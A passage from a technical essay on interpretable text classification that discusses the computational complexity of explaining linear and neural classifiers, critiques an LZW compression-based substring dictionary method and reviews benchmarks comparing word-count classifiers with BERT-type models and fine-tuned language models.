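| What is the smallest change that reverses the label? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
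| Do these features guarantee the label? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many combinations of the other features give this label? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists regard as manageable. No polynomial method exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, and #P, a class of counting problems, is probably harder than all of these.

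Linear classifiers have an advantage on three of the four questions, but the last, which involves counting, is formally as hard for them as for networks. The counting is easy for the film classifier. If a review contains "dull", there are 16 ways to include or omit the other four words, and the 8 that include "good" are favourable. With thousands of words and precise weights, the task resembles counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Barceló and colleagues show that the task becomes manageable for linear classifiers if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a program can always approximate the answer for them efficiently. Neither result holds for networks under standard assumptions.

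To explain a whole classifier, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, look for a set of features that determines the label of every possible text. In the film classifier such a set must include "not", although its weight is small, because a review with neither "good" nor "dull" scores 0.2 without "not" and −0.1 with it. Proving that a word with a small weight never matters requires showing that no combination of the other words brings the score close enough to the threshold for that word to change the label. For linear classifiers, selecting the features is coNP-complete, while selecting them for a single text takes polynomial time. For decision trees and neural networks, selecting features for all texts is easier than for one. Linearity therefore helps a person who asks about one rejected email more than it helps an auditor who wants to know which words can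 ever affect the result.

Later work shows that this advantage is easily lost. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each see a single feature. The number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason for a prediction grows only in proportion to the number of features. If each small network may see several features, even a fixed number, the problem becomes as hard as for neural networks in general. Two-word atoms create a similar dependence, since the effect of "good" varies with "not", but this is only an analogy because the theorem doesn't cover simple weights on pairs of words. Refaeli and colleagues also found ways around the problem, such as requiring a stricter guarantee that holds even if every small network fills in the missing features differently.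 For example, "not" could be present for one atom and absent for another. The resulting explanations may be longer than necessary, but they are correct and take much less computation to find.

The guarantee behind a sufficient reason must also hold for every possible selection of dictionary words, including texts no one would write, such as one with 50,000 different words and no grammar. *Hard to Explain* (2024) restricts the question to realistic inputs. If a neural network is used to identify those inputs, the computational difficulty depends mainly on that network, so a linear classifier loses much of its advantage. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that the problem remains intractable for neural networks even when a high probability replaces the guarantee.

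None of these theorems depends on what the features mean. A program can find a sufficient reason as quickly for a linear classifier with hashed features as for one with word features, but it will then report that feature 48,211 guarantees the label. Conversely, a neural network that takes word counts as input belongs in the hard column of the table, even though people can read all its inputs. The results are therefore evidence about linear models and networks, but not about whether words are more transparent than embeddings.

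The complexity results also describe how difficulty grows for a whole class of models, while Lipton was comparing individual ones. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible input combinations, and a computer can try them all. A linear classifier with 100,000 weights is in the easy class, but its smallest sufficient reason for classifying a long email might be a list of 200 words. A program would find the list almost at once, but the recipient might not understand the decision any better after reading it. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people's subjective judgement, and they do not present their measure as definitive.

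## A substring dictionary built by data compression

With two-word atoms, a linear classifier can handle negation, but a dictionary of every two-word run is far too long to read. Wan and colleagues use a data compression algorithm to find atoms, since compression works by reusing recurring strings. Their program scans the training texts for strings, uses the labels to keep those that best separate the classes, describes each text by the kept strings, and trains a small classifier on these descriptions.

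### Scanning the texts

The compression algorithm is Lempel-Ziv-Welch (LZW), which Terry Welch proposed in 1984. GIF images and the Unix program compress use it, according to *A Survey of Data Compression Algorithms and their Applications* (2025). LZW builds a dictionary in one pass through the data, starting with an entry for each individual symbol. At each step the program finds the longest string ahead of it that the dictionary already contains, adds that string plus the next symbol as a new entry, and continues from that symbol. A compressor would also write out a short code for each string it finds, but Wan and colleagues drop the codes because they need only the dictionary. A symbol is a character in one version of their program and a whole word in the other.

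If the training texts are the text messages "free call now" and "free call today", the program joins them into one sequence, "free call now free call today". The word version starts with the atoms "free", "call", "now" and "today".

| Longest known string | Next word | New atom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| free | call | free call |
| call | now | call now |
| now | free | now free |
| free call | today | free call today |

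Only "today" is then left, and the scan ends with eight atoms. One of them, "now free", occurs in neither message, because "now" ends the first and "free" begins the second. The dictionary lacks "call today", which does occur, because the scan had already used "call" in "free call". Most of the new atoms have occurred only once. An atom can grow by one symbol when the scan meets it again, so atoms lengthen slowly in the character version. After both messages, its longest atoms are three-character fragments such as "fre" and "all", and it would need more messages to reach "free".

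A marker between messages would prevent atoms like "now free". Wan and colleagues decided against one, arguing that such atoms might be useful in some datasets and that the next step would probably remove them anyway. The second argument holds for "now free", because the next step counts the messages that contain each atom, and no message contains this one.

The order of the texts causes more trouble. If "free call today" came first, the four new atoms would be "free call", "call today", "today free" and "free call now", and only "free call" would be the same as before. Paskov, West and colleagues had warned against taking features from Lempel-Ziv compressors for this reason in *Compressive Feature Learning* (2013). They tested features from LZ77, an older relative of LZW, on posts from two newsgroups, one about atheism and one about computer graphics. The classifier made significantly more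 errors when the posts were joined group by group or in random order than when posts from the two groups alternated.

Wan and colleagues shuffled their texts ten times and found no statistically significant difference in the results, which is reassuring about accuracy. But two dictionaries can be equally accurate and still contain different atoms, just as the paired neural networks in the previous section gave the same labels for different reasons. Someone who reads the atoms to learn what distinguishes spam would want the list to stay the same after a shuffle, and the accuracy figures don't show whether it does.

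### Choosing atoms with the labels

The scan ignores the labels, so the program next gives each atom a score for "discriminative power". Let cₘ(d) be the number of texts in class m that contain the atom d, let n(d) be the total over all M classes, and let pₘ = cₘ(d) / n(d) be the share that falls in class m. The score is

power(d) = n(d) × [log₂ M − Σₘ pₘ log₂(1/pₘ)]

The sum inside the brackets is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 if all the texts with the atom belong to one class, and log₂ M if they are spread evenly over the classes, in which case the atom scores 0. Multiplying by n(d) gives higher scores to atoms that occur in many texts. The program keeps the k atoms with the highest scores, and the user sets k.

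Wan and colleagues illustrate the formula with six texts, two in each of three classes. One atom occurs in both texts of class 1 and in one text of each other class. Its shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.5, and log₂ 3 is about 1.585, so it scores 4 × (1.585 − 1.5) = 0.34. Another atom occurs only in the two texts of class 1 and scores 2 × 1.585 = 3.17. The values printed in the paper are 2 and 4, which the formula gives for four classes, since log₂ 4 = 2.

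These two atoms rank in the same order with three classes or four, but other atoms might not. In a larger collection, an atom could occur in twelve texts with the same split of 50%, 25% and 25%. It would score below the pure atom with three classes (1.02 against 3.17) but above it with four (6 against 4). If the program contained the same error as the example, it would favour common atoms over informative ones.

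Another weakness of the formula is that it compares an atom's shares across the classes with an even split, even when the classes differ greatly in size. In the spam dataset, 86.6% of the text messages are legitimate. A word unrelated to spam would have about the same percentage of its messages in the legitimate class, and the formula would give it 0.43 for each message that contains it, or about 430 for 1,000 messages. A word that occurs in 100 spam messages and no legitimate ones scores only 100, although it is a much better clue. Comparing the shares with the actual class proportions would correct this. The published atoms do include words as common as "it" and "at".

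Scoring atoms one at a time has mixed effects on the problems from the previous section. The word "the", which cancelled the effect of a review's length, occurred in every review of both classes, so it would score 0 and drop out, and its misleading weight could not arise. In the negation example, the reviews "good" and "not bad" were favourable, and "bad" and "not good" were unfavourable. The atoms "good", "bad" and "not" each occur in one favourable and one unfavourable review and score 0, while "not good" and "not bad" score 1. These two are exactly the phrases that a linear classifier needs, and the formula selects them if the scan has found them. But if the program kept only those two, the one-word reviews "good" and "bad" would contain no atoms, and no classifier could tell them apart.

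### Describing a text by its nearest atoms

In the coding step of Wan and colleagues, the program covers a text from left to right with whichever dictionary atoms come closest. It does this instead of just recording which atoms the text contains because, after the selection, most of a text matches nothing in the dictionary.

At each position, the program compares every atom with a stretch of text of the same length. It counts the places where the two differ (the Hamming distance) and divides by the atom's length. It chooses the atom with the smallest result, or the longest one if several tie, sets that atom's feature to 1, and moves on to the rest of the text. The row contains only ones and zeros, so it doesn't record how often or in what order the atoms were used.

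The printed listing of this algorithm has two errors. It moves forward by the distance instead of the atom's length, so the program would get stuck on a perfect match, which has distance 0. It also keeps comparing atoms with the start of the whole text instead of the start of the remaining text. The following example assumes the obvious corrections to both.

Suppose the word version has kept two atoms, "free call" and "now", and must describe the message "fine now". "Free call" differs from "fine now" in both words, which gives 2/2 = 1. "Now" differs from "fine", which gives 1/1 = 1. Because they tie, the program picks the longer atom, which covers the whole message. It therefore switches on "free call", neither word of which is in the message, and leaves "now" off even though the message contains it.

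In the character version, "free" and "fine" have the same first and last letters, so their distance is 0.5. "Call" and "fine" don't match in any position. If "free" and "call" were the only atoms in the dictionary, "fine" would activate "free".

Correcting the slips does not remove this behaviour, because the authors intended approximate matching. They point out that a reduced dictionary cannot reproduce new texts without loss, and they chose the nearest atom to keep the loss small. That makes sense for compression, but it removes much of the advantage of using words for a person who wants to read the classifier. In the film classifier, the weight of "dull" applied to reviews that contained "dull", whereas here a weight applies to any text in which its atom was the nearest available match at some point in the scan, whether or not the text contains that atom.

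A person therefore can't tell which features are on just by reading the message. They have to replay the scan, which depends on all the other atoms and on where the previous match ended. One extra letter at the start of a message can shift every later comparison. A person can do the replay on paper, and it gives the same answer each time. But an explanation that lists "free call" as a reason for blocking "fine now" is wrong about the message, even if it might convince someone who hasn't seen it.

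In the word version, when no atom matches the upcoming text in any word, all atoms tie at distance 1 and the longest is chosen. With a small dictionary this will happen in most texts, so the feature named after the longest atom is closer to a sign that the text contains words missing from the dictionary than a sign that it contains that atom.

The mismatch also undermines the selection step. The program chose its atoms by counting the texts that contain them exactly, but an atom that occurs only in spam may be the nearest match in many legitimate messages. Switching on an atom only where it occurs exactly would solve these problems. The published results don't include this variant, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, would be lost.

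### Accuracy on six datasets

The last step trains either a linear support vector machine (SVM), which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, or a neural network with one hidden layer. Wan and colleagues report whichever did better. They describe a training set and a test set for each dataset but no third set for choosing between the classifiers, so the choice may have raised their scores a little. Using a neural network is also hard to reconcile with their description of every step as white-box, because they object to hidden layers in other people's classifiers.

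They compared the two versions of their method with nine others on text-message spam, fake and real news, tweets about Apple, sentences from film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and a second set of film reviews. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last column is the score of the better dictionary version minus the best competing score.

| Dataset | Dictionary, words | Dictionary, characters | Best other method | Difference |
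| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam messages | 97.96 | 98.02 | 98.79 (SVM) | −0.77 |
| Fake and real news | 98.92 | 98.76 | 97.89 (Text GCN) | +1.03 |
| Apple tweets | 83.48 | 81.24 | 93.42 (Bi-LSTM) | −9.94 |
| SST-2 | 81.52 | 83.57 | 90.68 (Text GCN) | −7.11 |
| AG News | 56.41 | 54.21 | 92.53 (fastText) | −36.12 |
| Movie reviews | 43.61 | 29.41 | 82.13 (RCNN) | −38.52 |

Text GCN is a neural network that works on a graph linking words to the documents they occur in. Bi-LSTM and RCNN are networks that process a text word by word. fastText averages word embeddings and applies a linear classifier to the result.

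Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that their method deviates from the best models "by only 2%" on datasets with a limited vocabulary. This loosely fits the first two rows, where the dictionary trails by 0.77 points in one and leads by 1.03 in the other. Whether it fits any other rows depends on which datasets count as having a limited vocabulary. The researchers introduce the first four datasets as short texts with many repeated words, but when they discuss the results, they group two of them, Apple tweets and SST-2, with the broad-vocabulary datasets. Across all four, the dictionary trails by an average of 4.2 points, entirely because of its results on Apple tweets and SST-2.

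The good scores also need context. A spam filter that let everything through would classify 86.6% of the messages correctly. The test set is a fifth of a collection of 5,574 messages, so the 0.77-point difference between the dictionary and the SVM is eight or nine messages. The plain SVM scored highest, ahead of every neural network in the comparison, which suggests that spam of this kind is easy for simple methods in general. The dictionary beat all its competitors only on fake news, and that dataset has flaws that a later section describes.

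None of the nine other methods is a pretrained transformer such as BERT, although the paper discusses BERT and GPT-2 as related work. The table therefore compares the dictionary with earlier networks and doesn't show how far it is behind pretrained transformers. This hardly matters for AG News and the movie reviews, where the dictionary scored more than 25 points below every other method in the table.

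### The movie-review scores

If the movie reviews fall into two classes of equal size, guessing gives 50%, and the dictionary's 43.61% and 29.41% are worse than guessing. The classes are probably equal, because Text GCN's score on these reviews in the table, 76.74%, exactly matches its score in the paper that introduced it. *Graph Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2018) used 5,331 favourable and 5,331 unfavourable reviews.

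A score of 29.41% is too low to be due to chance. On the 3,554 test reviews that Yao and colleagues used, random guessing would rarely score more than two points from 50%. The classifier is therefore detecting a real difference between the classes but assigning the labels the wrong way round. Reversing all its answers would give 70.59%, better than the SVM in the same table (68.93%). One possible explanation is an error in the program or the data.

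Another possible explanation is that Wan and colleagues used different reviews. The paper they cite for the dataset is about predicting ratings on a scale, and they describe the texts as long, whereas the two-class reviews are single sentences of about 20 words. With three or four classes, 43.61% could be above chance. But the row would then compare scores on different tasks, at least for Text GCN, and the difference of 38.52 points would be meaningless.

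### Is low repetition to blame?

The authors attribute their low scores to LZW's dependence on repetition. Few strings recur in texts with a rich vocabulary, so the scan produces a huge number of atoms. Each atom is rare, which leaves little basis for selecting among them.

LZW was derived from LZ78, which also splits a text into strings, each made of an earlier string plus one more symbol. *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments* (2024) describes a classifier that builds a separate tree of such strings for each class and assigns a new text to the class whose tree predicts it best. It correctly classified 98.12% of emails in a spam dataset but only 75.62% of film reviews from IMDb, where guessing gives 50%. On the same reviews, Paskov and colleagues reached 90.6% using all runs of up to five words. So varied prose does seem to be hard for this family of algorithms,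 but not nearly hard enough to push a classifier below chance.

AG News is the better test, because other researchers have classified the same news texts by compression. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) uses ordinary compression programs such as gzip. One of its methods joins the training texts of each class into a single file and compresses it, then adds the text to be classified at the end and compresses the file again. If the added text shares many strings with the class, the compressed file grows little. The method chooses the class whose compressed file grows least.

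This kind of method scored 90.6% when trained on all of AG News, against 92.7% for the best conventional classifier using TF-IDF on words and two-word sequences. It scored 80.0% with 1,000 training texts and 51.3% with ten texts per class. Wan and colleagues had the standard training set, but their 56.41% is much closer to the result with ten texts per class than to the result with the full set. The vocabulary of AG News is equally rich for both methods, so if low repetition were the main obstacle, the ordinary compressors should have failed as well.

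The SST-2 results support the same conclusion. SST-2's sentences come from the collection of one-sentence film reviews that Yao and colleagues used. If Wan and colleagues also used that collection, their character version scored 83.57% on one selection of its sentences and 29.41% on another, and a difference in vocabulary can hardly explain that gap.

The steps after the scan are more likely causes. Ordinary compressors tend to have a limited memory (gzip usually looks back over only 32 kilobytes, as Hurwitz and colleagues note), but they reuse the strings they find there and encode the rest of the text exactly. The dictionary method keeps only some of its atoms and then fits the text to them, even where none matches exactly. When a text has a richer vocabulary, less of it matches exactly, and the program switches on more features for atoms the text doesn't contain. This is only a conjecture.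 Testing it would take an experiment that keeps the scan and replaces the coding step, but Wan and colleagues report results only for the complete method.

### How small the classifier is

On the spam messages, the character version found 62,236 atoms and kept 23. The whole process took 67 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, and the classifier was right 98.02% of the time. This is the most impressive result in the paper. Twenty-three strings is not far from the seven or so items Rudin thinks people can handle at once.

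With a list this short, even the neural network can be tested on every possible input, because 23 features that are either on or off allow only about 8.4 million combinations. A computer could try them all and identify exactly which sets of atoms guarantee the label "spam". The results would still be in terms of the atoms that the coding step switches on, and several of those would be fragments of words.

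They also compare the number of parameters (learned numbers) in each model. Theirs has about 70,000, while a convolutional network has 3.06 million, a recurrent network 7.65 million and Text GCN 21.74 million. The abstract's figure of 10% therefore understates the reduction, because 70,000 is between 0.3% and 2.3% of these. It is less clear what the 70,000 parameters are, since a linear classifier with 23 features and two classes needs only 24, one weight per feature and a bias. The total may include the dictionary from before the selection, which is about the right size.

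The table of model sizes leaves out the small competitors that won on two of the datasets, an SVM on spam and fastText on AG News. Those would be the obvious alternatives for someone who wants a light classifier.

### The information-plane measure

Wan and colleagues also evaluate their dictionaries without training a classifier. They use information theory to measure how much a text's features reveal about the original text and how much they reveal about its label. A good representation reveals little about the text and a lot about the label, because it discards whatever doesn't help with classification. For any given amount of information about the text, the information about the label has a theoretical maximum, and these maxima form a curve called the information bottleneck boundary.

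As the dictionary grows from two atoms to many, it traces its own curve below this boundary. The authors measure the gap with the information plane area ratio (IPAR), which is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the dictionary's curve. A value of 0 would mean the dictionary is as good as theory allows. They computed IPAR for the character version.

| Dataset | IPAR | Accuracy, characters |
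| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam messages | 0.367 | 98.02 |
| Fake and real news | 0.382 | 98.76 |
| Apple tweets | 0.524 | 81.24 |
| SST-2 | 0.538 | 83.57 |
| Movie reviews | 2.043 | 29.41 |
| AG News | 2.577 | 54.21 |

They conclude that a lower ratio goes with higher accuracy. The datasets fall into three pairs, and the conclusion holds from one pair to another. Within every pair, however, the dataset with the lower ratio has the lower accuracy. The ratio therefore distinguishes a dictionary that works from one that fails badly, but the accuracy scores do that too.

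The IPAR does not measure whether people can read the features. Replacing each atom with a random code number would not change the rows of ones and zeros or the IPAR.

### Earlier substring dictionaries

Long before this, other researchers had built substring classifiers that avoided some of these problems. The basic difficulty is the number of possible substrings. "Free call now" has 13 characters and 91 substrings, and a text of 1,000 characters has about half a million. In *Extracting Key-Substring-Group Features for Text Classification*, Zhang and Lee (2006) dealt with this by sorting substrings into groups and giving an SVM one feature per group.

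*Text Categorization with All Substring Features* (Okanohara and Tsujii, 2008), a report that became a conference paper the following year, showed that a program can take every substring into account without listing them all. In the two example messages, "ree cal" occurs twice, both times as part of "free call". The two strings would have identical columns, like "special" and "effects" in the previous section, so the program needs only one of them. It can therefore consider only maximal substrings, those that occur less often when any character is added at either end. The number of maximal substrings and the time needed to find them grow only in proportion to the length of the text.

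Training then includes a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so the selection considers how atoms work together instead of scoring each one alone. Okanohara and Tsujii report higher accuracy than with a bag of words. They mention that useful substrings can be very long, such as signatures and templates. These may predict very well in one collection of texts but be useless in another.

The closest relative of the LZW dictionary is the method of Paskov and colleagues, who also choose features by compression but wrote their own compressor for the purpose. It stores a dictionary of word runs and rebuilds each text from pointers to the entries. Each entry costs as much as it has words, and each pointer has a fixed price. The program looks for the dictionary with the lowest total cost. With a price of 0.5 per pointer, the two messages could be stored in these ways:

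| Dictionary | Cost of entries | Pointers | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| free, call, now, today | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| free call, now, today | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| free call now, free call today | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The dictionary that minimizes total storage has three atoms, where LZW had eight. It treats "free call" as a unit because the two words always occur together. If each pointer took 2 units of storage, storing the messages whole would take the least space, so the storage assigned to a pointer controls how long the atoms get. The order of the messages doesn't affect the compressed size. A pointer can't cross from one text into another, which rules out "now free". Each feature counts how often the program used an atom that appears in the text.

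Finding the dictionary that exactly minimizes the compression objective is hard, so the program approximates it. Its solutions had objective values at most 0.6% above the minimum for a relaxed version of the problem, which is a lower bound on the true minimum.

Paskov and colleagues tested the features with logistic regression. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 20 topics, the compressed dictionary gave 83.0% accuracy and the full set of runs of up to five words gave 82.8%. On the IMDb film reviews, the two gave 90.4% and 90.6%, both higher than an earlier result with word embeddings (88.9%). The program compressed training and test texts together, though without using labels, whereas a working classifier would have to describe texts that did not exist when the dictionary was built. *Data Representation and Compression Using Linear-Programming Approximations* (2015) describes a successor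 that also compresses the dictionary itself, so that long atoms are made of shorter ones.

These results show that compression can choose readable features without losing accuracy, for both film reviews and news-like topics. The dictionaries are much larger, though. Compression reduced tens of millions of word runs to hundreds of thousands, which is still too many for a person to read through, as are the 62,236 atoms from which Wan and colleagues picked 23.

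## Benchmark comparisons of word counts and neural classifiers

Wan and colleagues' compression dictionary classified only 56% of the AG News texts correctly. Word counts with a linear SVM score about 92 out of 100 on the same collection, according to *A Thorough Benchmark of Automatic Text Classification* by Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025). Since word counts are also readable, the dictionary's poor result is not evidence against readable features in general. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the dictionary scored higher than word counts (83.6 versus 78.9), though the two papers divided the sentences into training and test sets differently.

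The benchmark also includes pretrained transformers, which were missing from Wan and colleagues' comparison.

### A benchmark of 22 datasets

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves compared three kinds of classifier on 22 datasets for tasks such as recognizing a text's topic or sentiment. The first kind, which needs the least computation, feeds TF-IDF features to a linear SVM or logistic regression. The second uses BERT-type networks such as RoBERTa, which are much larger. The third uses the largest models, which are open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including LLaMA 3.1. The researchers fine-tuned the language models on the same labelled texts they used to train the linear classifiers, instead of just describing the task in a prompt.

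They used cross-validation, which divides a dataset into equal parts, trains a method on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been the test set. This makes it less likely that a method wins because the test texts happened to suit it.

The scores are macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the texts given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's texts that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes, so a class with 100 texts counts as much as one with 4,000. A method can therefore label more texts correctly than another and still have a lower macro-F1. *On the Cost-Effectiveness of Stacking of Neural and Non-Neural Methods* (Gomes, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from sorting university web pages into seven classes of 137 to 3,705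 pages. BERT labelled 86.0% of the pages correctly and a linear SVM with TF-IDF labelled 81.4%, but the SVM had the higher macro-F1, 71.5 against 66.4, because BERT did worse on some of the rare classes.

Averaged over the 22 datasets, the language models beat the word-count methods by about 7 points and the BERT-type networks by about 2. The language models also took about 590 times as long as the word-count methods, or almost ten hours for every minute, mostly because of fine-tuning. The researchers recommend language models to people who need the best score and have the resources to run them, RoBERTa as a compromise, and logistic regression or an SVM where resources are limited.

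### Where the gap lies

An average of 7 points is a poor guide to any particular task. The table compares the linear SVM with LLaMA 3.1 on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | Linear SVM | LLaMA 3.1 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | forum posts, about 300 words | 89.8 | 90.4 | 0.6 |
| WOS-5736 | abstracts of research papers | 91.2 | 91.9 | 0.7 |
| AG News | news items, about 37 words | 91.8 | 95.7 | 3.9 |
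| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews, about 20 words | 78.9 | 96.5 | 17.6 |
| TREC | questions, about 10 words | 68.8 | 96.1 | 27.3 |

The labels in 20 Newsgroups, WOS-5736 and AG News are topics, and topics have their own vocabulary. A post about ice hockey will probably contain "goalie", "puck" or the name of a team, and any one of these is enough to identify the topic, regardless of word order. Even so, the 3.9-point gap on AG News is large for someone who has to correct the mistakes, because LLaMA 3.1 makes roughly half as many as the word-count classifier.

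Text length also matters. In *Baselines and Bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) tested one linear method on two collections of film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable. It classified 91.2% of full-length reviews correctly, but only 79.4% of single sentences. The collection of full reviews was also larger, so length may not explain the whole difference, but it would help because reviewers repeat their verdict in different words in a long review. If a classifier were right about 79% of single sentences and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over three sentences would be right 89% of the time.

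If the earlier argument about negation is right, short texts are hard to classify because their meaning depends on how the words combine. The benchmark contains many such texts in its copy of MPQA, a set of short phrases that express opinions. In that copy, which is on Hugging Face, the phrases labelled negative include "no quick fix", "far from perfect" and "nobody is happy". They also include "is happy", probably because the people who labelled it saw a longer sentence. Without that sentence, a classifier could get the label right only by memorizing it.

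Wang and Manning added two-word atoms to an ordinary SVM, which should close much of the gap if negation is the main problem. Accuracy on the single sentences rose from 76.2% to 77.7%, a small gain compared with the 17.6 points between the SVM and LLaMA 3.1 on SST-2, whose sentences come from the same source. Longer-range negation may account for some of the rest. Rare words are another likely cause, since a sentence of 20 words has only one or two that express an opinion, and the training texts may contain these rarely or never. A linear classifier ignores words absent from its training texts, while a pretrained network's earlier training data included most of them.

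### The question words in TREC

TREC has the largest gap of the five, and some of it may come from preprocessing. The task is to sort questions by the type of answer expected: a person, a place, a number, a description, an abbreviation or some other thing. In "Who founded Rome?", "When did Rome fall?" and "Where is Rome?", the question word indicates the type.

*The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey, describes removing stop words (common words like "the" and "of") as the most frequent preprocessing step in the literature. Stop lists often include "who", "when", "where" and "how". Without these words, the SVM would receive only "founded Rome", "fall Rome" and "Rome", while LLaMA 3.1 would still receive the whole question. The gap between them would then be partly due to the stop list.

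The benchmark lists 3,032 features for TREC, whereas the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a software library, gives a vocabulary of 8,700 words. A filter evidently removed almost two thirds of the words. A stop list contains a few hundred words at most, so most of the missing words must be something else, probably words that occur in only one question. The total would be about the same with or without the question words, so it doesn't show whether a stop list removed them. The MPQA phrases on Hugging Face still contain "no" and "not", but a stop list could have removed those words later, since it would normally take effect when the program counts the words.

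An older result suggests that word counts can do better, but it is an accuracy figure rather than a macro-F1. Zhang and Lee's *Question Classification Using Support Vector Machines* (2003) reports that a linear SVM with single words classified about 86% of TREC's 500 test questions correctly. Macro-F1 weights the six classes equally, so abbreviations determine a sixth of it even though TREC has very few questions about them. A classifier with an F1 of 86 on the other five classes and zero on abbreviations would have a macro-F1 of 71.7, close to the benchmark's 68.8.

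Training the SVM with and without question words would take minutes and would show how much they affect the gap. Until someone does this, 27.3 points is best treated as an upper estimate of the accuracy lost by using word counts on TREC. Some gap would probably remain even with question words included, because many questions begin with "what". "What city", "what year" and "what painter" ask for a place, a number and a person, and a linear classifier has to learn each of these nouns separately.

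### Simple classifiers before the benchmark

Researchers have repeatedly found that simple classifiers do better than expected. In 2016, Joulin and colleagues introduced fastText in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*. FastText was often as accurate as the deep networks of its time and could train on a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor.

fastText also blurs the line between words and embeddings. Like any linear classifier on averaged word vectors, it in effect gives each word one fixed weight per class, and anyone can calculate these weights by multiplying the word vectors by the classifier's weights. This works less well for n-grams, because fastText hashes them, and several n-grams may have to share a vector.

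BERT improved text classification, but not on every dataset. Cunha, Mangaravite and colleagues made more than 1,500 measurements for *On the cost-effectiveness of neural and non-neural approaches and representations* (2021). On smaller datasets, non-neural methods that needed less compute were among the best. Transformers did best on larger datasets, but by modest margins over well-tuned competitors, and they took up to 23 times as long to train.

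On 20 Newsgroups, Gomes and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 89.2 with TF-IDF and a linear SVM, 85.4 with BERT and 74.0 with XLNet, another transformer. The SVM trained in 22 seconds and BERT in over an hour, though on different machines. The comparison favoured the SVM somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings for each dataset but used published settings for the networks. By 2025, LLaMA 3.1 had moved slightly ahead on this dataset, but it needed much more computation.

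In *Linear Classifier: An Often-Forgotten Baseline for Text Classification* (2023), Lin and colleagues argue that people should always run a linear classifier on word counts alongside a network. Sometimes the linear classifier is good enough. If a fine-tuned BERT scores lower, it may have been trained badly, which is hard to notice without a baseline.

In *"Low-Resource" Text Classification* (2023), Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of two texts by how much space gzip saves when it compresses them together rather than separately. They gave each new text the label of its nearest neighbours among the training texts, and reported that this beat BERT on five datasets unlike BERT's training data. The programmer Ken Schutte then found that the code looked at two neighbours and, when their labels differed, counted the answer as correct if either label was right. Correcting this lowered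 most of the scores. Juri Opitz's *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (2023) replaced gzip with a simple measure of word overlap and got similar or better results in less time, which suggests that gzip was mostly detecting shared words.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Four Shades of Life Sciences* (Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner, 2025) classified 2,603 health texts as scientific, popular, alternative-medical or disinformation. A linear SVM with a 1,000-word dictionary reached an F1 of 0.97, and BioBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 0.986. The difference is roughly eight texts on a test set of about 500, and the two classifiers were tested on different sets. BioBERT's score also depended on when training stopped. The version that reads the first 512 tokens of each text scored 0.984 after three passes through the training data and 0.935 after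 four.

Both scores are high partly because each class came from its own publishers. All the scientific texts are from the repository PubMed Central, and all the disinformation is from five websites or networks of websites, including Natural News and Infowars. A classifier can do well by recognizing a website's house style. The SVM's strongest words for popular texts include "says", which is common in magazine articles, and the fragment "re" (from "you're" or "we're") counts towards disinformation. The researchers removed disclaimers and other standard passages, and they tested BioBERT on new topics, where it did about as well as before. However, these texts came from the same publishers, and Seidlmayer and colleagues recommend testing on entirely different sources.

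*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tested methods for library work on 62,899 documents written to order by language models. One task was to assign each document to one of 21 Library of Congress subject classes. TF-IDF came third among 25 configurations, with a macro-F1 of 0.869, behind two recent embedding models, the better of which scored 0.889. TF-IDF came first at recognizing a document's register, such as technical or casual. It did less well at identifying which of 133 kinds of document each one was, such as a sermon or a map, scoring 0.174 against 0.261 for the best embedding model.

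Bommarito used embedding models with at most 600 million parameters and trained a classifier on top of each without fine-tuning the model itself. Fine-tuning would probably have raised the neural scores, as it did in the 22-dataset benchmark. The documents also name their own subject unusually often, which suits word counting. The name of the subject class appears in 23% of them, compared with 9% of the passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitized books. Deleting all words related to the labels lowered the subject scores by about 3.4 points on average across 21 models, while deleting the same number of random words made almost no difference.

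For this ranking, the program compressed the TF-IDF word columns into 256 columns, each a weighted sum of all the words, so no column can be labeled with a single word. As with fastText, though, a person can multiply the classifier's weights back through the compression to get one weight per word.

*SHELF* is also the only one of these comparisons to include a recent commercial language model. GPT-5.6-luna scored 0.586 on the subject task from a prompt alone, far below TF-IDF. The comparison is unequal because TF-IDF was trained on 37,795 labelled documents and GPT-5.6-luna was given none. A library without labelled documents could still use the prompt, but it could not train a word-count classifier. Prompts are also hard to get right. For one of the four models that Bommarito prompted, the choice of settings changed the score by more than 0.4.

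None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. Better models can't widen the gap much on SST-2 or TREC, where LLaMA 3.1 already scores above 96. They could improve more on 20 Newsgroups, where LLaMA 3.1 and the SVM are both about 10 points short of perfect, although some posts may be impossible to match to the right newsgroup.

### Scores on texts from elsewhere

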